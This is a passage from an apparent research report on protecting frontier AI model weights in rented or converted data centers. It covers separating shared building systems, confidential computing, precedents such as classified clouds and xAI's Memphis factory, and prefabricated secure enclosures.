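The management network connects to each server's baseboard management controller, a small second computer that works even when the main operating system isn't running. An intruder who controls this computer can change how the server starts and may gain access to everything on it. Guo and Tomlinson list leaked passwords and insecure remote access among the controllers' known weaknesses. Sharing the management network therefore exposes data and makes sabotage easy.

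These controllers already use a separate network, so splitting it off mostly requires cabling, switches and software. The developer gives its racks their own management network and runs it from a room inside the secure area, without moving any walls. But the provider has to give up remote control of its own machines, and someone on site has to do the work its staff used to do remotely.

The provider may still want temperature and power readings, which a data diode can send out of the enclave, but these count toward the one-megabit limit discussed earlier. If 200 racks each have 100 sensors, and each sensor sends a 32-bit reading every second, they produce 640 kilobits per second, or 64 percent of the limit. Sending a reading every ten seconds instead would cut this to 6.4 percent. The developer could also share only readings from sensors on the pipes and cables outside the racks, since those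 sensors need no connection to the servers.

### Building controls and remote maintenance

A data center's building management system includes the control-room software that runs its pumps, valves and breakers. Anthony Ferrante, who heads cybersecurity at the consultancy FTI, says in Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) that people aren't thinking about this equipment. The main danger is sabotage, but data is also at risk if the building's network connects to a customer's. NPSA's *Protecting your physical perimeter and buildings* therefore tells tenants to find out whether their network is connected to the building's.

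An electrician can often separate the controls for one hall while the hall keeps running. The pumps and valves that serve only that hall get their own controllers, and a one-way link sends their status to the landlord's control room. The landlord can see a fault but can't send a command, so an operator inside the secure area has to respond. Equipment that serves the whole building, such as a central chiller plant, stays under the landlord's control unless the developer takes over the building.

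Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from Red Zones. NPSA advises against wireless fire detection because an attacker might set it off to help with a second attack. Replacing these devices with wired ones is ordinary cabling work.

Makers of chillers, generators and backup batteries often monitor and repair their products over the internet. NPSA's *Cyber security risks for users* (2023) describes such outside connections as possible "pathways into the heart of data centre operations". The main risk is sabotage, though a contractor whose account also gives access to servers could steal data. The owner can unplug the link, send fault logs out through a data diode and have the contractor come in person. These changes are technically simple, but the contracts may be harder to change, because a manufacturer may make its warranty or guaranteed response time conditional on remote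 access.

### Where the fiber comes in

Fiber from outside carriers usually arrives in a "meet-me room", where networks connect to each other. NPSA treats this room as part of each customer's perimeter, although the customer doesn't control it and traffic passing through may be unencrypted. Someone with access could copy that traffic or cut the connection. An air-gapped enclave has no internet traffic to send, which removes most of this risk, and the paired encryptors protect the contents of any link to another site. An eavesdropper would still learn when the sites communicate and how much data they exchange.

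A contractor can bypass the meet-me room by running the developer's cables through a separate duct straight into the secure area. This requires construction outside the developer's space, but only cabling work inside it. NPSA also recommends locks and sensors on the underground chambers where cables join. In a shared building, the landlord has to agree to the duct and to the locks and sensors.

### Power: duplicate it or accept outages

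Switchgear is the equipment that connects, disconnects and protects electrical circuits. Sharing it reveals little beyond the overall pattern of power use, but a fault or a deliberate act in a shared switch room can shut down every tenant at once. Separating it requires a dedicated feeder from the substation to a new switchboard for the secure hall. The switchboard needs its own room, and connecting it causes an outage unless the hall has a spare feed. Some data center companies now build their own substations, according to Bloomberg Government, but few rented sites have room for another one.

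Sharing generators exposes almost no data, and a generator failure matters only if the grid fails at the same time, whether by chance or because someone caused both. Duplicating the generators mainly requires space. Backing up a 30-megawatt cluster would take ten three-megawatt diesel generators plus one or two spares, each about the size of a shipping container. They would also need fuel tanks and probably a new air-quality permit.

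A developer that worries only about theft could leave all of this shared. If the power fails, a training run restarts from its last checkpoint and the company loses hours of work. Comer and Young likewise decided that their facility should tolerate interruptions. The locks, alarms and guards' equipment must stay on, but they use so little power that batteries and one small generator are enough. A company that is racing a rival or expects sabotage would consider an outage more harmful, so full duplication would be worth much more to it.

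### Chilled water and fire suppression

A cooling failure leaves less time to respond, because chips at current densities overheat and shut down very quickly once the coolant stops. Liquid-cooled halls already keep their coolant loop separate from the building's chilled water, so contaminated water from another tenant can't reach the chips. But a saboteur could still stop the chilled water or let it get too warm.

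A tank of cold water would cool the hall long enough for an orderly shutdown. Thirty megawatts of heat for ten minutes comes to 18 billion joules. Water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius absorbs about 42,000 joules per kilogram, so the tank has to hold about 430 cubic meters. A cylinder eight meters across and nearly nine meters tall would hold that much and might fit in a corner of a parking lot. Keeping the cluster running without the landlord's cooling plant requires a full set of chillers, pumps and pipes, and most existing sites don't have the roof or yard space for them.

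Fire systems create an unusual risk because they are designed to open doors and bring people in. A false alarm can stop the machines, empty the building of guards and let uncleared firefighters into the hall. The direct danger is sabotage, but a thief could also exploit the confusion. An owner can install separate detectors and a separate supply of fire-suppression gas for the secure hall, often without shutting the hall down. But fire codes generally require one alarm system for the whole building, and no tenant can opt out of an evacuation. The developer therefore needs a plan to guard the doors from outside and search the hall afterwards.

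Fire can also spread from a neighboring building. *Data Centre Security*, the British guidance for owners, cites a March 2021 fire at the Strasbourg campus of the French cloud company OVHcloud that destroyed one of four data centers and damaged another. Separate detectors and gas bottles wouldn't have prevented the damage to the second building, because only distance or a strong fire wall protects against a fire next door.

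### Who has to agree

The table sorts the shared items by what is at risk and the kind of work needed. Its entries apply to a liquid-cooled hall with its own coolant loop.

| Shared item | What is at risk | How to split it | What that requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other tenants | Data and operation | Reserved machines, then a whole hall | Software, then a new lease or walls |
| Building technicians | Data and operation | Equipment outside the hall, or cleared staff | Plant space or staff |
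| Server management controllers | Data and operation | Separate network run from inside | Cabling and software |
| Building controls | Operation | Separate controllers, one-way status link | Cabling; whole building for central plant |
| Vendors' remote links | Operation, sometimes data | Unplug them, send logs through a diode | Cabling and new contracts |
| Fiber entry | Data if unencrypted, operation | Encryptors and a separate duct | Cabling; landlord's consent outside |
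| Switchgear | Operation | Dedicated feeder and switchboard | Plant space and perhaps an outage |
| Generators | Operation, if the grid also fails | Separate generators, or accept outages | Plant space |
| Chilled water | Operation | Cold-water tank, or separate chillers | Some space, or a great deal |
| Fire suppression | Operation, sometimes data | Separate detectors and gas supply | Cabling; whole building for the alarm |

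A developer can use software, cabling and staff to separate most of the items that put data at risk. The items that need new power or cooling equipment mainly affect whether the hall keeps running. An existing building therefore looks considerably better to a developer that fears only theft than to one that also fears sabotage. The main exception is that a developer can't keep strangers out of other parts of a shared building. Ferrante told Bloomberg Government that sharing also makes it harder to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

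There are still no rules for sharing utilities between Red Zones. Thiergart and colleagues list the separation of power, cooling and fire suppression as an open question, so a developer can't look up whether two zones may use the same chillers. Work on this continues, and NIST's (2026) agenda for a July workshop includes a session on building systems and a talk by the SL5 Task Force's Luis Cosio on "AI705", a set of additions to ICD 705 for frontier AI data centers. NIST is also revising its general guide to industrial control system security and planned to release a draft later in 2026.

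### Relying on the chip instead of the building

Much of this separation would matter less if the chips could protect the weights by themselves, which confidential computing attempts to achieve. The weights stay encrypted in storage and on the way to the accelerator. When the accelerator starts, it measures its own firmware and software and signs the result with a secret key that the manufacturer put into the hardware. A separate server checks the signature and releases the decryption key only if the accelerator is genuine and runs approved code. The accelerator then decrypts the weights internally and encrypts sensitive data again before sending it out. Irregular, an AI security company, describes the work inside such a protected area as invisible from outside, even though the data there is unencrypted.

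In a rented hall, this could reduce the danger from the provider's administrators, from compromised management controllers and from anyone who taps a cable or steals a drive. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have worked out a design for confidential inference that covers both users' data and the model. (Pattern Labs has since become Irregular.)

For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society to rank areas of work by importance. Confidential computing came fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights, which has yet to be developed, came eighth. The ranking shows what the group wants people to work on. Several of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells security services to AI companies. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers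 check for bias.

Companies are starting to use confidential computing. VentureBeat reports a survey by the market researcher IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes the technology, in which 18 percent of organizations had it in production and 57 percent were piloting it. These are ordinary businesses protecting ordinary data, so the survey is weak evidence of how well the technology would hold up against a state.

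Thiergart and colleagues found several gaps in the hardware available when they wrote their draft. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to isolate memory and check code, so an attacker who breaks into that area also weakens the accelerator's protection. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, doesn't require users to trust the main processor. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin generation extends encryption across a whole rack. This would help against taps on the links between chips.

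Another gap is that an attacker who controls the server may be able to leak data by running approved operations in an unusual order. The accelerator's firmware could enforce a fixed order, or the developer could merge many small operations into a few larger programs and check each one thoroughly. The second method doesn't depend on the chipmaker, but it makes more work for the developer's engineers.

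Physical attack is the limitation that matters most for the building. Chipmakers' published threat models for these products exclude it, so the makers don't promise protection against someone who can open a server and probe the hardware. The weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip while it computes, and a state agency with a stolen or borrowed machine could spend months examining it. The SL5 draft therefore calls for chips that detect tampering and, where needed, erase their secrets, though even perfect chips wouldn't protect the power supply or cooling.

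A developer in a rented hall can therefore use today's confidential computing to rely less on the landlord's software and administrators, but it still has to control who can touch the machines.

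## Secure computing in converted and shared commercial buildings: the record so far

Commercial landlords already rent guarded data halls to governments, and AI companies have turned an old factory into one of the world's largest computing sites, but no public case combines the two. Most accredited data centers whose history is public were built for government customers from the start. The best-documented conversion has no publicly known accreditation.

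### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave, which rents computing to leading AI developers, and Leidos, a US defense contractor, announced in July 2026 that they would work together on an AI cloud for American intelligence and defense agencies. CoreWeave (2026) "plans to offer" training and inference inside SCIF-accredited data centers, using the same technology it sells commercially. Leidos will support accreditation and run cyber operations. A frontier developer seeking secure space might want a similar arrangement.

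CoreWeave and Leidos haven't disclosed whether the data centers for their classified AI cloud are conversions or purpose-built. Their announcement gives no site, capacity, price or opening date. The amount of computing installed will depend on the agencies' needs and budgets. *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) identifies clearance, rather than chips, as the constraint.

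The timing suggests that CoreWeave will move into halls that someone else has already accredited. CoreWeave announced only in October 2025 that it would pursue authorization under FedRAMP, the US government's security program for cloud services (CoreWeave, 2025), and the Leidos deal came nine months later. *Leasing SCIF Space*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, puts the usual time for accrediting a SCIF at 12 to 18 months (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025). If CoreWeave does rent accredited space, the project will show how well AI hardware fits into a secure building, but not whether an owner can make an ordinary building secure.

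### Isolated government clouds

Amazon has run classified clouds for longer. In 2014 its cloud division, AWS, opened the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work, and in 2017 it added a region for Secret data. By 2025 it had a second Secret region and a second Top Secret region. Amazon gives these dates but no power figures, and doesn't say what kind of buildings the regions occupy.

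Amazon chose new buildings for its next expansion. In the fall of 2025 it announced plans to spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 gigawatts of government AI and supercomputing capacity, with construction to begin in 2026. The company gave no locations or detailed schedule, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet that covers government technology. The total includes GovCloud, which handles sensitive but unclassified work, and Amazon hasn't published the classified share.

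A later plan, announced in August 2026, gives a better idea of the classified part. Amazon and Nvidia said they would install 100,000 GPUs for government work at Impact Level 6 and above, which cover data classified Secret or higher. The GPUs would draw about 210 megawatts at the 2.1 kilowatts per chip used earlier for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. That is several times what a training run of 10^26 operations needs, but only about a fifth of the power of the largest AI site, the Anthropic–Amazon campus in New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts that campus's computing equipment at about 1,037 megawatts, though such estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4.

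Private companies can now rent some of this space. In June 2026, Amazon announced AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which gives defense contractors a physically separate environment for their own classified work. Previously, each contractor had to build and maintain one itself. The service is for companies on classified government programs, which limits its value as a precedent for AI developers, because a commercial model's weights normally aren't classified.

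Among the cases here, only Microsoft modified an existing AI system for top-secret use. It spent 18 months putting a model based on GPT-4 on an air-gapped cloud, which included "overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa" (Manson, 2024, *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*). The model could read files but not learn from them, and about 10,000 people could in theory use it. The service went live in May 2024, before the intelligence agencies had tested and accredited it.

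This is weak evidence for retrofitting a building. Microsoft hasn't disclosed the system's power, what it changed in the data hall, or whether the Iowa machine itself ever handled secrets. William Chappell, who led the work, told Manson that the team didn't know how to do it when it began in 2022, so an unknown part of the 18 months went into solving the problem for the first time. The software side has since become routine. In January 2026 Microsoft made GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's newest reasoning model, available in both its Secret and Top Secret clouds (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure*, 2026). Recent frontier models therefore already run in isolated government facilities, though only for inference.

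Google and Oracle also sell isolated clouds to the US government, but there is even less public information about the buildings and their power.

### Rented halls for government customers

In colocation, customers put their own computers in a building that another company runs. The operator QTS has data centers in Northern Virginia, Texas and Colorado that accept only US federal work. QTS (2024) says these are not "facilities previously used for some other purpose". It offers anything from ten racks to ten megawatts and adds power in blocks of 1.5 megawatts. The ten-megawatt maximum is about a third of what the 30-megawatt training run would need. QTS says it can add power in about six months, while other providers might take two years.

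One agency can have a whole hall accredited for itself, or several can share a hall with walls or cages between them. QTS keeps power and cooling equipment in a room next to each hall, so its technicians can make repairs without going near the customer's computers. It hires American firms and US citizens for construction and has surveillance technicians document the work. These details come from QTS's own brochure, which doesn't name any accredited hall or give its size.

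Equinix's campus in Culpeper, Virginia, has strong outer protection but isn't suited to AI hardware. The specification sheet *CU1 Culpeper IBX Data Center* (2023) lists ten-foot earth banks, fences that stop vehicles, armed guards, and at least 150 feet between buildings and unauthorized vehicles. The buildings also shield against radio signals, although Equinix doesn't give the shielding in decibels. Equinix's *Culpeper CU1* describes the site as purpose-built for government agencies and regulated businesses.

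Each cabinet at Equinix's CU1 data center gets only about four kilowatts, so a single 200-kilowatt AI rack would use the allowance of 50 cabinets. The building has six diesel backup generators. Two are spares, and the other four supply nine megawatts for the whole building. Forty-five such AI racks would use all of that before any cooling. To house a frontier cluster, Equinix would have to replace most of the building's power and cooling systems, but it could keep the fences and guards.

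Tenants can reuse a landlord's compliance documents. Equinix's *Securing Critical Infrastructure for the Public Sector* (2025) explains that an independent assessor documents how the building meets FISMA, the US law on protecting federal information systems, and government customers add those documents to their own security plans. Some landlords also have staff with clearances. COPT, a property company with more than 30 data centers for the US government and large cloud providers, has over 150 people with security credentials. An AI developer renting from such a landlord might not need to bring in its own electricians.

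None of these approvals is equivalent to SL5. CU1 meets FISMA's "High" standard, which applies to unclassified federal systems. A SCIF or a Top Secret cloud must meet much stricter rules, and some government sites may well meet SL5. But their accreditation alone doesn't establish that, and the results of any mock attacks on them aren't public.

### A factory in Memphis

The AI company xAI built its Colossus 1 cluster in a former Electrolux appliance factory, a 785,000-square-foot building that had stood empty since 2020. The newsletter infrastructureresearch reports in *The Factory That Changed Everything* that a holding company bought the building for $35 million in December 2023, and xAI leases it. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in NewsNation's *Elon Musk finally reveals ‘why Memphis’ for xAI supercomputer* that xAI chose the factory because builders had quoted 18 to 24 months for a new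 data center, and he thought waiting that long would mean certain defeat.

Satellite images and other records in Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* show work starting at xAI's site on April 24, 2024. By August 11 the site had the equivalent of 25,000 H100 chips running at 35 megawatts. By September 2, 131 days after the first visible work, it had 100,000 at 139 megawatts, which is close to the 122 days that xAI advertises. Epoch AI dates the 200,000th chip to around February 17, 2025, 168 days after the first 100,000, while R&D World repeats the company's statement that the doubling took 92 days. The site reached 340 megawatts in July 2025, at an estimated total cost of $12.9 billion.

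The conversion was fast because the slow outdoor work was already done. The factory had a roof, walls, roads, drainage and an industrial electricity supply, and its floor was designed for heavy machinery. xAI could fit out the interior immediately, with no old computers to remove and no customers to keep online. It could also lay out the halls for liquid cooling from the start. Reusing the shell saved little money, since $35 million is about 0.3 percent of the total cost.

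The electricity supply was not large enough, however. The city utility estimated that Colossus would need up to 150 megawatts (Fortune, 2024), but the site soon outgrew that. Epoch AI found that a second substation was nearly connected in March 2025, and its satellite images first show a third connected in February 2026. xAI also replaced all the air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Fortune described alarm in Memphis at how hastily officials had approved the project, and the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, later appealed a permit for gas turbines.

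For its second Memphis site, xAI put turbines just across the border in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests the company may have done so to get faster approval. A developer that needs this much power can't assume that an old factory will already have it.

Memphis is also an unusually successful case. Developers publicize conversions that finish in record time, but rarely those that stall over power or permits, or that fail an inspection, so 122 days is not a reliable guide to how long a conversion usually takes.

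In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to use all of the converted factory's capacity, more than 300 megawatts. It now runs its models there on chips owned by a competitor, SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. If Anthropic wanted SL5 protection there, it would need SpaceXAI's consent and would have to upgrade the site while it was full and running.

| Project | Building before | Power | Time | Public cost | Accreditation |
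|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave and Leidos | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No date | Not disclosed | SCIF, planned |
| Amazon's government expansion | None, new construction | Nearly 1,300 MW planned | Start in 2026 | Up to $50 billion | Partly Secret and Top Secret, planned |
| Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 | Existing AI supercomputer, building unknown | Not disclosed | 18 months | Not disclosed | Pending at launch |
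| QTS federal sites | None, purpose-built | Up to about 10 MW per customer | About 6 months to add power | Not disclosed | Per hall, for each customer |
| Equinix CU1 | None, purpose-built | 9 MW of backup | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | FISMA High |
| xAI Colossus 1 | Empty factory | 139 MW, later 340 MW | 131 days to 139 MW | $12.9 billion with chips | None known |

Amazon's plan and Colossus 1 both cost about $38 million per megawatt. Computers make up most of both costs, so these totals can't show how much a secure building adds.

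### Why older data halls are harder to convert

Most of the builders and suppliers in Bisnow's *Retrofits Of Older Data Centers Are Not Part Of Developers' AI Playbook* would rather convert an appliance factory than an old data center. Smarak Bhuyan of Google said that designers were planning for around 10 kilowatts per rack only two years earlier, and that racks now commonly use as much as 200. Nvidia expects future generations to need a megawatt per rack. An old data center's switchgear, distribution equipment and backup batteries are all too small for these loads, so adding a few cables isn't enough.

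Rack weight is also a problem. Malcolm Ferguson of Hewlett Packard Enterprise said a full rack can weigh as much as a Ford F-150 pickup, roughly two metric tons. The floor at Equinix's CU1 can carry 250 pounds per square foot (about 1.2 tons per square meter), less than a third of the load from a two-ton rack standing on half a square meter. A steel frame could spread the load over about 1.7 square meters, but the owner would have to space the racks farther apart and check the raised floor under each one. A factory with a thick concrete slab avoids most of these problems.

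Cooling is often the hardest part. Ferguson said converting an air-cooled hall with customers still in it "is not going to happen", and recommended either purpose-designed pods outside the building or a hall nobody has used yet. Jay Brummett, president of Ares Technology Consultants, would knock the old building down, but said the largest cloud companies sometimes pay for a partial retrofit when they need to get a particular product to market quickly.

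Ryne Friedman of the firm hi-tequity disagrees, arguing in *Is retrofit now the fastest route to AI capacity?* that a retrofit often takes months while new construction takes years, and that the best candidates are often older data centers built for ordinary processors. An existing site can be the fastest way to get capacity in crowded markets, where land and new grid connections are scarce.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Friedman also expects owners to replace the batteries, switchgear and cooling, leaving mostly the shell, the site and the power connection. Friedman's argument about time refers to an "existing industrial building shell", which describes Memphis better than an old data center. They mainly disagree about whether the power connection is worth the trouble of clearing out everything else. Friedman gives no completed projects or costs. Ferguson and several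 of the others sell equipment for new AI halls, though some of that equipment would also go into a retrofit.

None of these objections applies to a hall built since 2024 for liquid-cooled racks.

### Running hall, emptied hall, bare shell

"Retrofit" covers projects that have little in common. Upgrading a running hall is the hardest, for both engineering and security reasons. Stolley and colleagues advise that tenants can't stay in a SCIF during this kind of renovation, and suggest modular or portable SCIFs as temporary space. Their advice is meant for offices, and moving staff out for a year is easier than moving a cluster. There is no public case of a running AI hall being upgraded to SCIF standard.

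The public record also contains almost nothing on data halls that the owner empties first, but offices may soon provide some evidence. Stolley and colleagues report that in 2025 the US government made its largest update to the SCIF rules in 15 years, requiring radio shielding in walls, ceilings and doors. They expect many, if not most, existing SCIFs to need a complete rebuild, and warn that retrofitting may cost more than rebuilding. Contractors have four to five years to comply, so many landlords will soon learn what shielding a room in an older building requires.

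The rebuild they describe replaces the secure room and usually keeps the building around it. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* found that this work is slow and expensive even for offices, and some landlords now build SCIFs before they have a tenant. One supplier offers finished suites six to eight months after signing, about half the usual time for a government project according to CSCI's *Secure Facilities as a Service (SFaaS)*. Neither case involves megawatts of power or large coolant pipes.

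A bare shell gives builders the most freedom because only the site and the frame are already fixed. Builders can shield the floor and vet everyone who works on the interior before any racks arrive.

Developers could also secure only part of a building. According to Lockwood, who keeps public notes on large computing clusters, xAI divided its first 100,000 chips among four halls of 25,000. Based on Epoch AI's power estimate, each hall drew about 35 megawatts. One hall could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under four months, so a developer could build a single shielded hall inside a factory and use the rest of the floor for less sensitive work.

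Security requirements would probably make a conversion slower than xAI's in Memphis. xAI had its first 100,000 chips running in a little over four months, while accrediting a SCIF typically takes 12 to 18 months. If both started on the same day, the hardware would be ready eight to 14 months before anyone could load protected weights onto it. The SL5 draft avoids the wait for government accreditation by letting a company accredit its own hall, but the person who signs the accreditation would be under pressure to approve it while billions of dollars of chips stood idle.

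## Modular and prefabricated secure enclosures

A secure room built mostly in a factory could shorten the wait between switching on the chips and loading protected weights. But manufacturers use "modular" and "prefabricated" for three different products. A prefabricated SCIF is a secure workspace, a shielded room is a metal box that blocks radio signals, and a computing module is a piece of a data center. A buyer who needs all three functions can't assume that a product built for one provides the other two.

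### Prefabricated SCIFs

The manufacturer builds a secure room in sections, and trucks deliver them. A contractor then sets the sections on a foundation, joins them, connects power, cooling and fiber, and installs the alarms. Adamo Security's *What to expect if you choose modular construction for your secure facility*, a manufacturer's guide, estimates that the room is about 75 percent complete on arrival and needs about two more months of work. Buyers save time because other crews can pour the foundation and dig the utility trenches while the factory builds the room.

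The National Counterintelligence and Security Center applies the same standards to containers and prefabricated rooms as to any other sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), wherever they are built. The buyer has to involve the accrediting official before ordering, and the official can accredit the room only once it is in place. The center also warns that manufacturers' claims that a product meets SCIF standards and needs no modification "may not be accurate".

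One documented example that houses servers is a small, 1,120-square-foot SCIF that Affordable Structures built for the US Air Force in the Nevada desert. Production began on January 2, 2021, and the Air Force moved in on April 25, according to *556th TES SCIF*, an award entry from the Modular Building Institute, a trade association. The servers needed 30 tons of air conditioning, enough to remove about 105 kilowatts of heat, which is roughly half of what one Vera Rubin rack produces. The entry reads like the builder's own account, and it gives no accreditation date.

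Government purchasing notices show that agencies want such rooms, but not how well the rooms work. SAM Daily's *Portable Special Access Program Facility (SAPF/SCIF)* (2021) records a request from Spangdahlem Air Base in Germany for a portable vault 44 feet long and 15 feet wide. In September 2026 the US Department of War (2026) announced a much larger program of about 50 mobile SCIFs for defense suppliers that have nowhere to do classified work. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that it is still unclear whether companies will have to pay to use them. An AI developer could use a similar unit as a secure office, but these units are designed as workspaces, not to house AI clusters.

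### Shielded rooms

Crews build shielded rooms either by bolting panels together or by welding steel sheets on site. A bolted room usually has plywood panels faced with steel, and a crew can take it apart and move it. Welded rooms take longer to build but keep their shielding better, because they have no bolted joints to loosen.

Manufacturers can test doors, vents and filters individually at the factory, but only a test of the finished room shows whether the joints are tight. A US military guide specification, NAVFAC's *Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), therefore requires a check for leaking seams, a measurement of the shielding and a final test in service. An independent laboratory or consultant must do the acceptance tests, and a manufacturer's certificate without the measurements isn't enough. Power, coolant and fiber connections pass through the shield, so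 a contractor has to finish them before the last tests.

Sources disagree about how much protection bolted rooms provide. NAVFAC recommends demountable rooms, which include "modular" ones, for a short service life at 50 dB, and its guide covers only rooms smaller than 50 square meters. *In Compliance Magazine* describes modular systems that reach 100 dB, which would let through 1/100,000 as much power as a 50 dB room. Both may be right, since a permanent room with new seals can outperform one that has been moved twice. A buyer who needs 100 dB for years should probably choose welded steel. ETS-Lindgren (2026) offers welded rooms for "large computer facilities", although that description comes from a sales datasheet.

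A shielded room still needs alarms, access control and vetted builders before an official can accredit it as a SCIF.

### Computing modules

A computing module may be anything from one prewired electrical room to a small, complete data center. Armada's *Unleashing American AI Dominance at the Edge* (July 2025) introduced a typical current example, Leviathan, a liquid-cooled, megawatt-scale set of modules. Armada says customers can move it and switch it on in "weeks, not years". The announcement names two energy companies that plan to use it, but no working site. Armada has also delivered a smaller module to a US Navy center for testing under a research agreement, according to EdgeIR's *U.S. Navy deploys Armada’s mobile edge data center for tactical operations* (2025).

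In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) modeled a 50-megawatt AI hall and estimated that full use of modules shortens construction by about 36 percent, or seven to nine months, and makes the hall about 8 percent cheaper. Vendors advertise savings of 50 to 85 percent, but those figures usually cover only one part of the work, such as overhead power distribution.

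Most of the time saved comes from doing electrical and cooling work in a factory while crews prepare the site. The factory can also run each module at full load before shipping it. Permits still take 12 to 13 months and groundworks about five. Commissioning, the testing of the whole installation, takes another three to eight months, and most of it has to happen on site because the grid connection, generators and batteries are only connected to each other there. Crews can test early modules while later ones are still arriving, but the final test requires all of them.

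Transport limits the size of a module. In the United States, a truck needs a special permit for loads wider than 102 inches (2.6 meters), and the weight limit leaves about 24 tons for the module. Loads wider than about 16 feet can trigger bridge reviews that take one to three weeks in each state. Road travel also shakes the equipment. One operator, Aligned, measured the forces by sending a three-megawatt module fitted with sensors from Utah to Omaha and back. A shielded module should have its seams retested after a trip like that.

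Prefabrication also reduces the number of outside workers on a site. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that electrical and mechanical work takes about 12,000 hours per megawatt in a conventional hall and 4,500 with modules. For 30 megawatts, that is 135,000 hours instead of 360,000. The other workers are in a factory, which is easier to guard than a construction site if the manufacturer agrees to vet its staff and control who enters.

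Most commercial manufacturers have had no reason to do that. Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* explains that an ordinary module has walls of insulated metal panels, no radio shielding and no record of who built it. Converting one usually means taking it out of service, removing the walls and ceiling, and adding shielding, filters and new doors, and an official may still refuse to accredit it. Armag sells purpose-built SCIF modules, so it benefits from making conversion sound difficult. But existing data halls also have the problem of missing construction records, and that problem is a good reason to write the security requirements into the order for a module.

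### What buyers have recorded

The University of Bristol's Isambard-AI, a British research supercomputer, is one of the better publicly documented examples. Crews broke ground for its main phase in a parking lot on June 3, 2024. Exactly a year later, all 5,280 GPUs were in place and the team was starting to power them up, according to the university's *Speed in every sense* (2025).

In *Co-design, deployment and operation of a Modular Data Centre*, Alam, Moore and colleagues (2025) report that the modules themselves caused little delay, as crews craned them into position and sealed them within a couple of days. The team needed extra effort to bring in more than four megawatts of power on schedule, and some local permits took longer than planned. To meet insurance and liability requirements, the team also had to redesign parts of the physical and digital security that buyers don't usually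 have to consider when a module stands in a secure facility. Some of the paper's authors work for the supplier, HPE, so their openness about these problems is useful.

JUPITER, at the Jülich research center in Germany, is several times larger. Its builder, Eviden, says it delivered the modular data center in nine months and the whole system in 15. Schöne reports in *Exascale computer Jupiter* that Jülich had planned a conventional building but dropped it because of rising costs and the tight schedule. A launch planned for November 2024 still slipped into 2025. The grid operator also had to install larger transformers.

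| Deployment | Product | Power | Time | Accreditation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Air Force, Nevada | Prefabricated SCIF with servers | About 105 kW of cooling | Under 4 months from production to use | Built for classified data; date not published |
| Isambard-AI, main phase | Computing modules | 4.6 MW | 12 months from groundbreaking to installation | None reported |
| JUPITER | Computing modules | Up to 17 MW | 9 months, or 15 with the computers | None reported |
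| Crusoe at Redwood Materials, Nevada | One-megawatt computing modules | 4 units, growing to 24 | Not disclosed | None reported |
| US mobile SCIFs | Prefabricated workspaces | Not disclosed | Announced September 2026 | Planned |

None of the large projects is reported to be accredited to handle secrets, and the type of room that is accredited is tiny by AI standards. These records therefore support the vendors' claims about speed much more strongly than any claim that a company can buy a secure AI cluster as prefabricated modules.

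### Thirty megawatts in one-megawatt boxes

The 30-megawatt training run estimated earlier needs about 14,300 accelerators in 199 racks. Including its share of cooling, each rack draws about 150 kilowatts, so a one-megawatt module holds six racks and 432 accelerators. The cluster therefore needs 34 modules, plus more for storage and network switches.

If each module is the size of a 40-foot shipping container, it has about 135 square meters of surface, and 34 of them have about 4,600. The 60-by-30-meter hall used as an example earlier has almost the same amount, 4,680 square meters. The two designs need about the same area of metal but very different numbers of openings:

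| Openings in the shield | 34 modules | One hall |
|---|---|---|
| Power-line filters of 400 amperes | 408 | 315 |
| Main coolant pipes | 68, each 12 cm wide | 10, each 30 cm wide |
| Doors | 68 | About 4 |
| Training links that cross a shield | About 14,300 | None |

The table assumes one power feed, two doors per module, and water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius and flows at about two meters per second. The modules need more filters because the count for each module is rounded up to a whole number. NAVFAC also asks for at least 10 percent extra filters of each type as spares, which is about 41 spares here.

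The training links are the biggest difference. In a typical cluster, each accelerator has its own 400-gigabit-per-second network connection, so 432 links run from each module to the central switches. If each link uses eight strands of optical fiber, the whole cluster has about 114,000 strands between boxes. A number of this size is realistic, since JUPITER's builders installed 36,000 high-performance cables for 24,000 GPUs.

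Fiber passes through a shield easily, and 100 meters of it adds only half a microsecond of delay. But the SL5 draft requires hardened conduit and alarms for all of these cables where they run outside the secure area. JUPITER's modules connect to a central corridor that carries power and network cables. A secure version could put the corridor and all the modules in one Red Zone, with guarded vestibules only at the corridor's ends. The corridor would have to be built on site to SCIF standards, which would offset some of the time saved by building the modules in a factory.

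A developer could also use fewer links. Suppose every module trains its own copy of a model with a trillion weights, and the modules combine their proposed changes after each step. With 10 million tokens of text per step, the computing takes:

6 × 10^12 weights × 10^7 tokens = 6 × 10^19 operations

6 × 10^19 ÷ 1.29 × 10^19 operations per second ≈ 4.7 seconds

The 6 is the usual number of operations per weight for each token. At two bytes per weight, each module has to send about 3.9 terabytes per step. This takes 0.2 seconds over all 432 links. With 27 links, it takes about three seconds, and most of the exchange can happen while the chips compute. With a single link, it takes 78 seconds, and the chips are idle more than 90 percent of the time.

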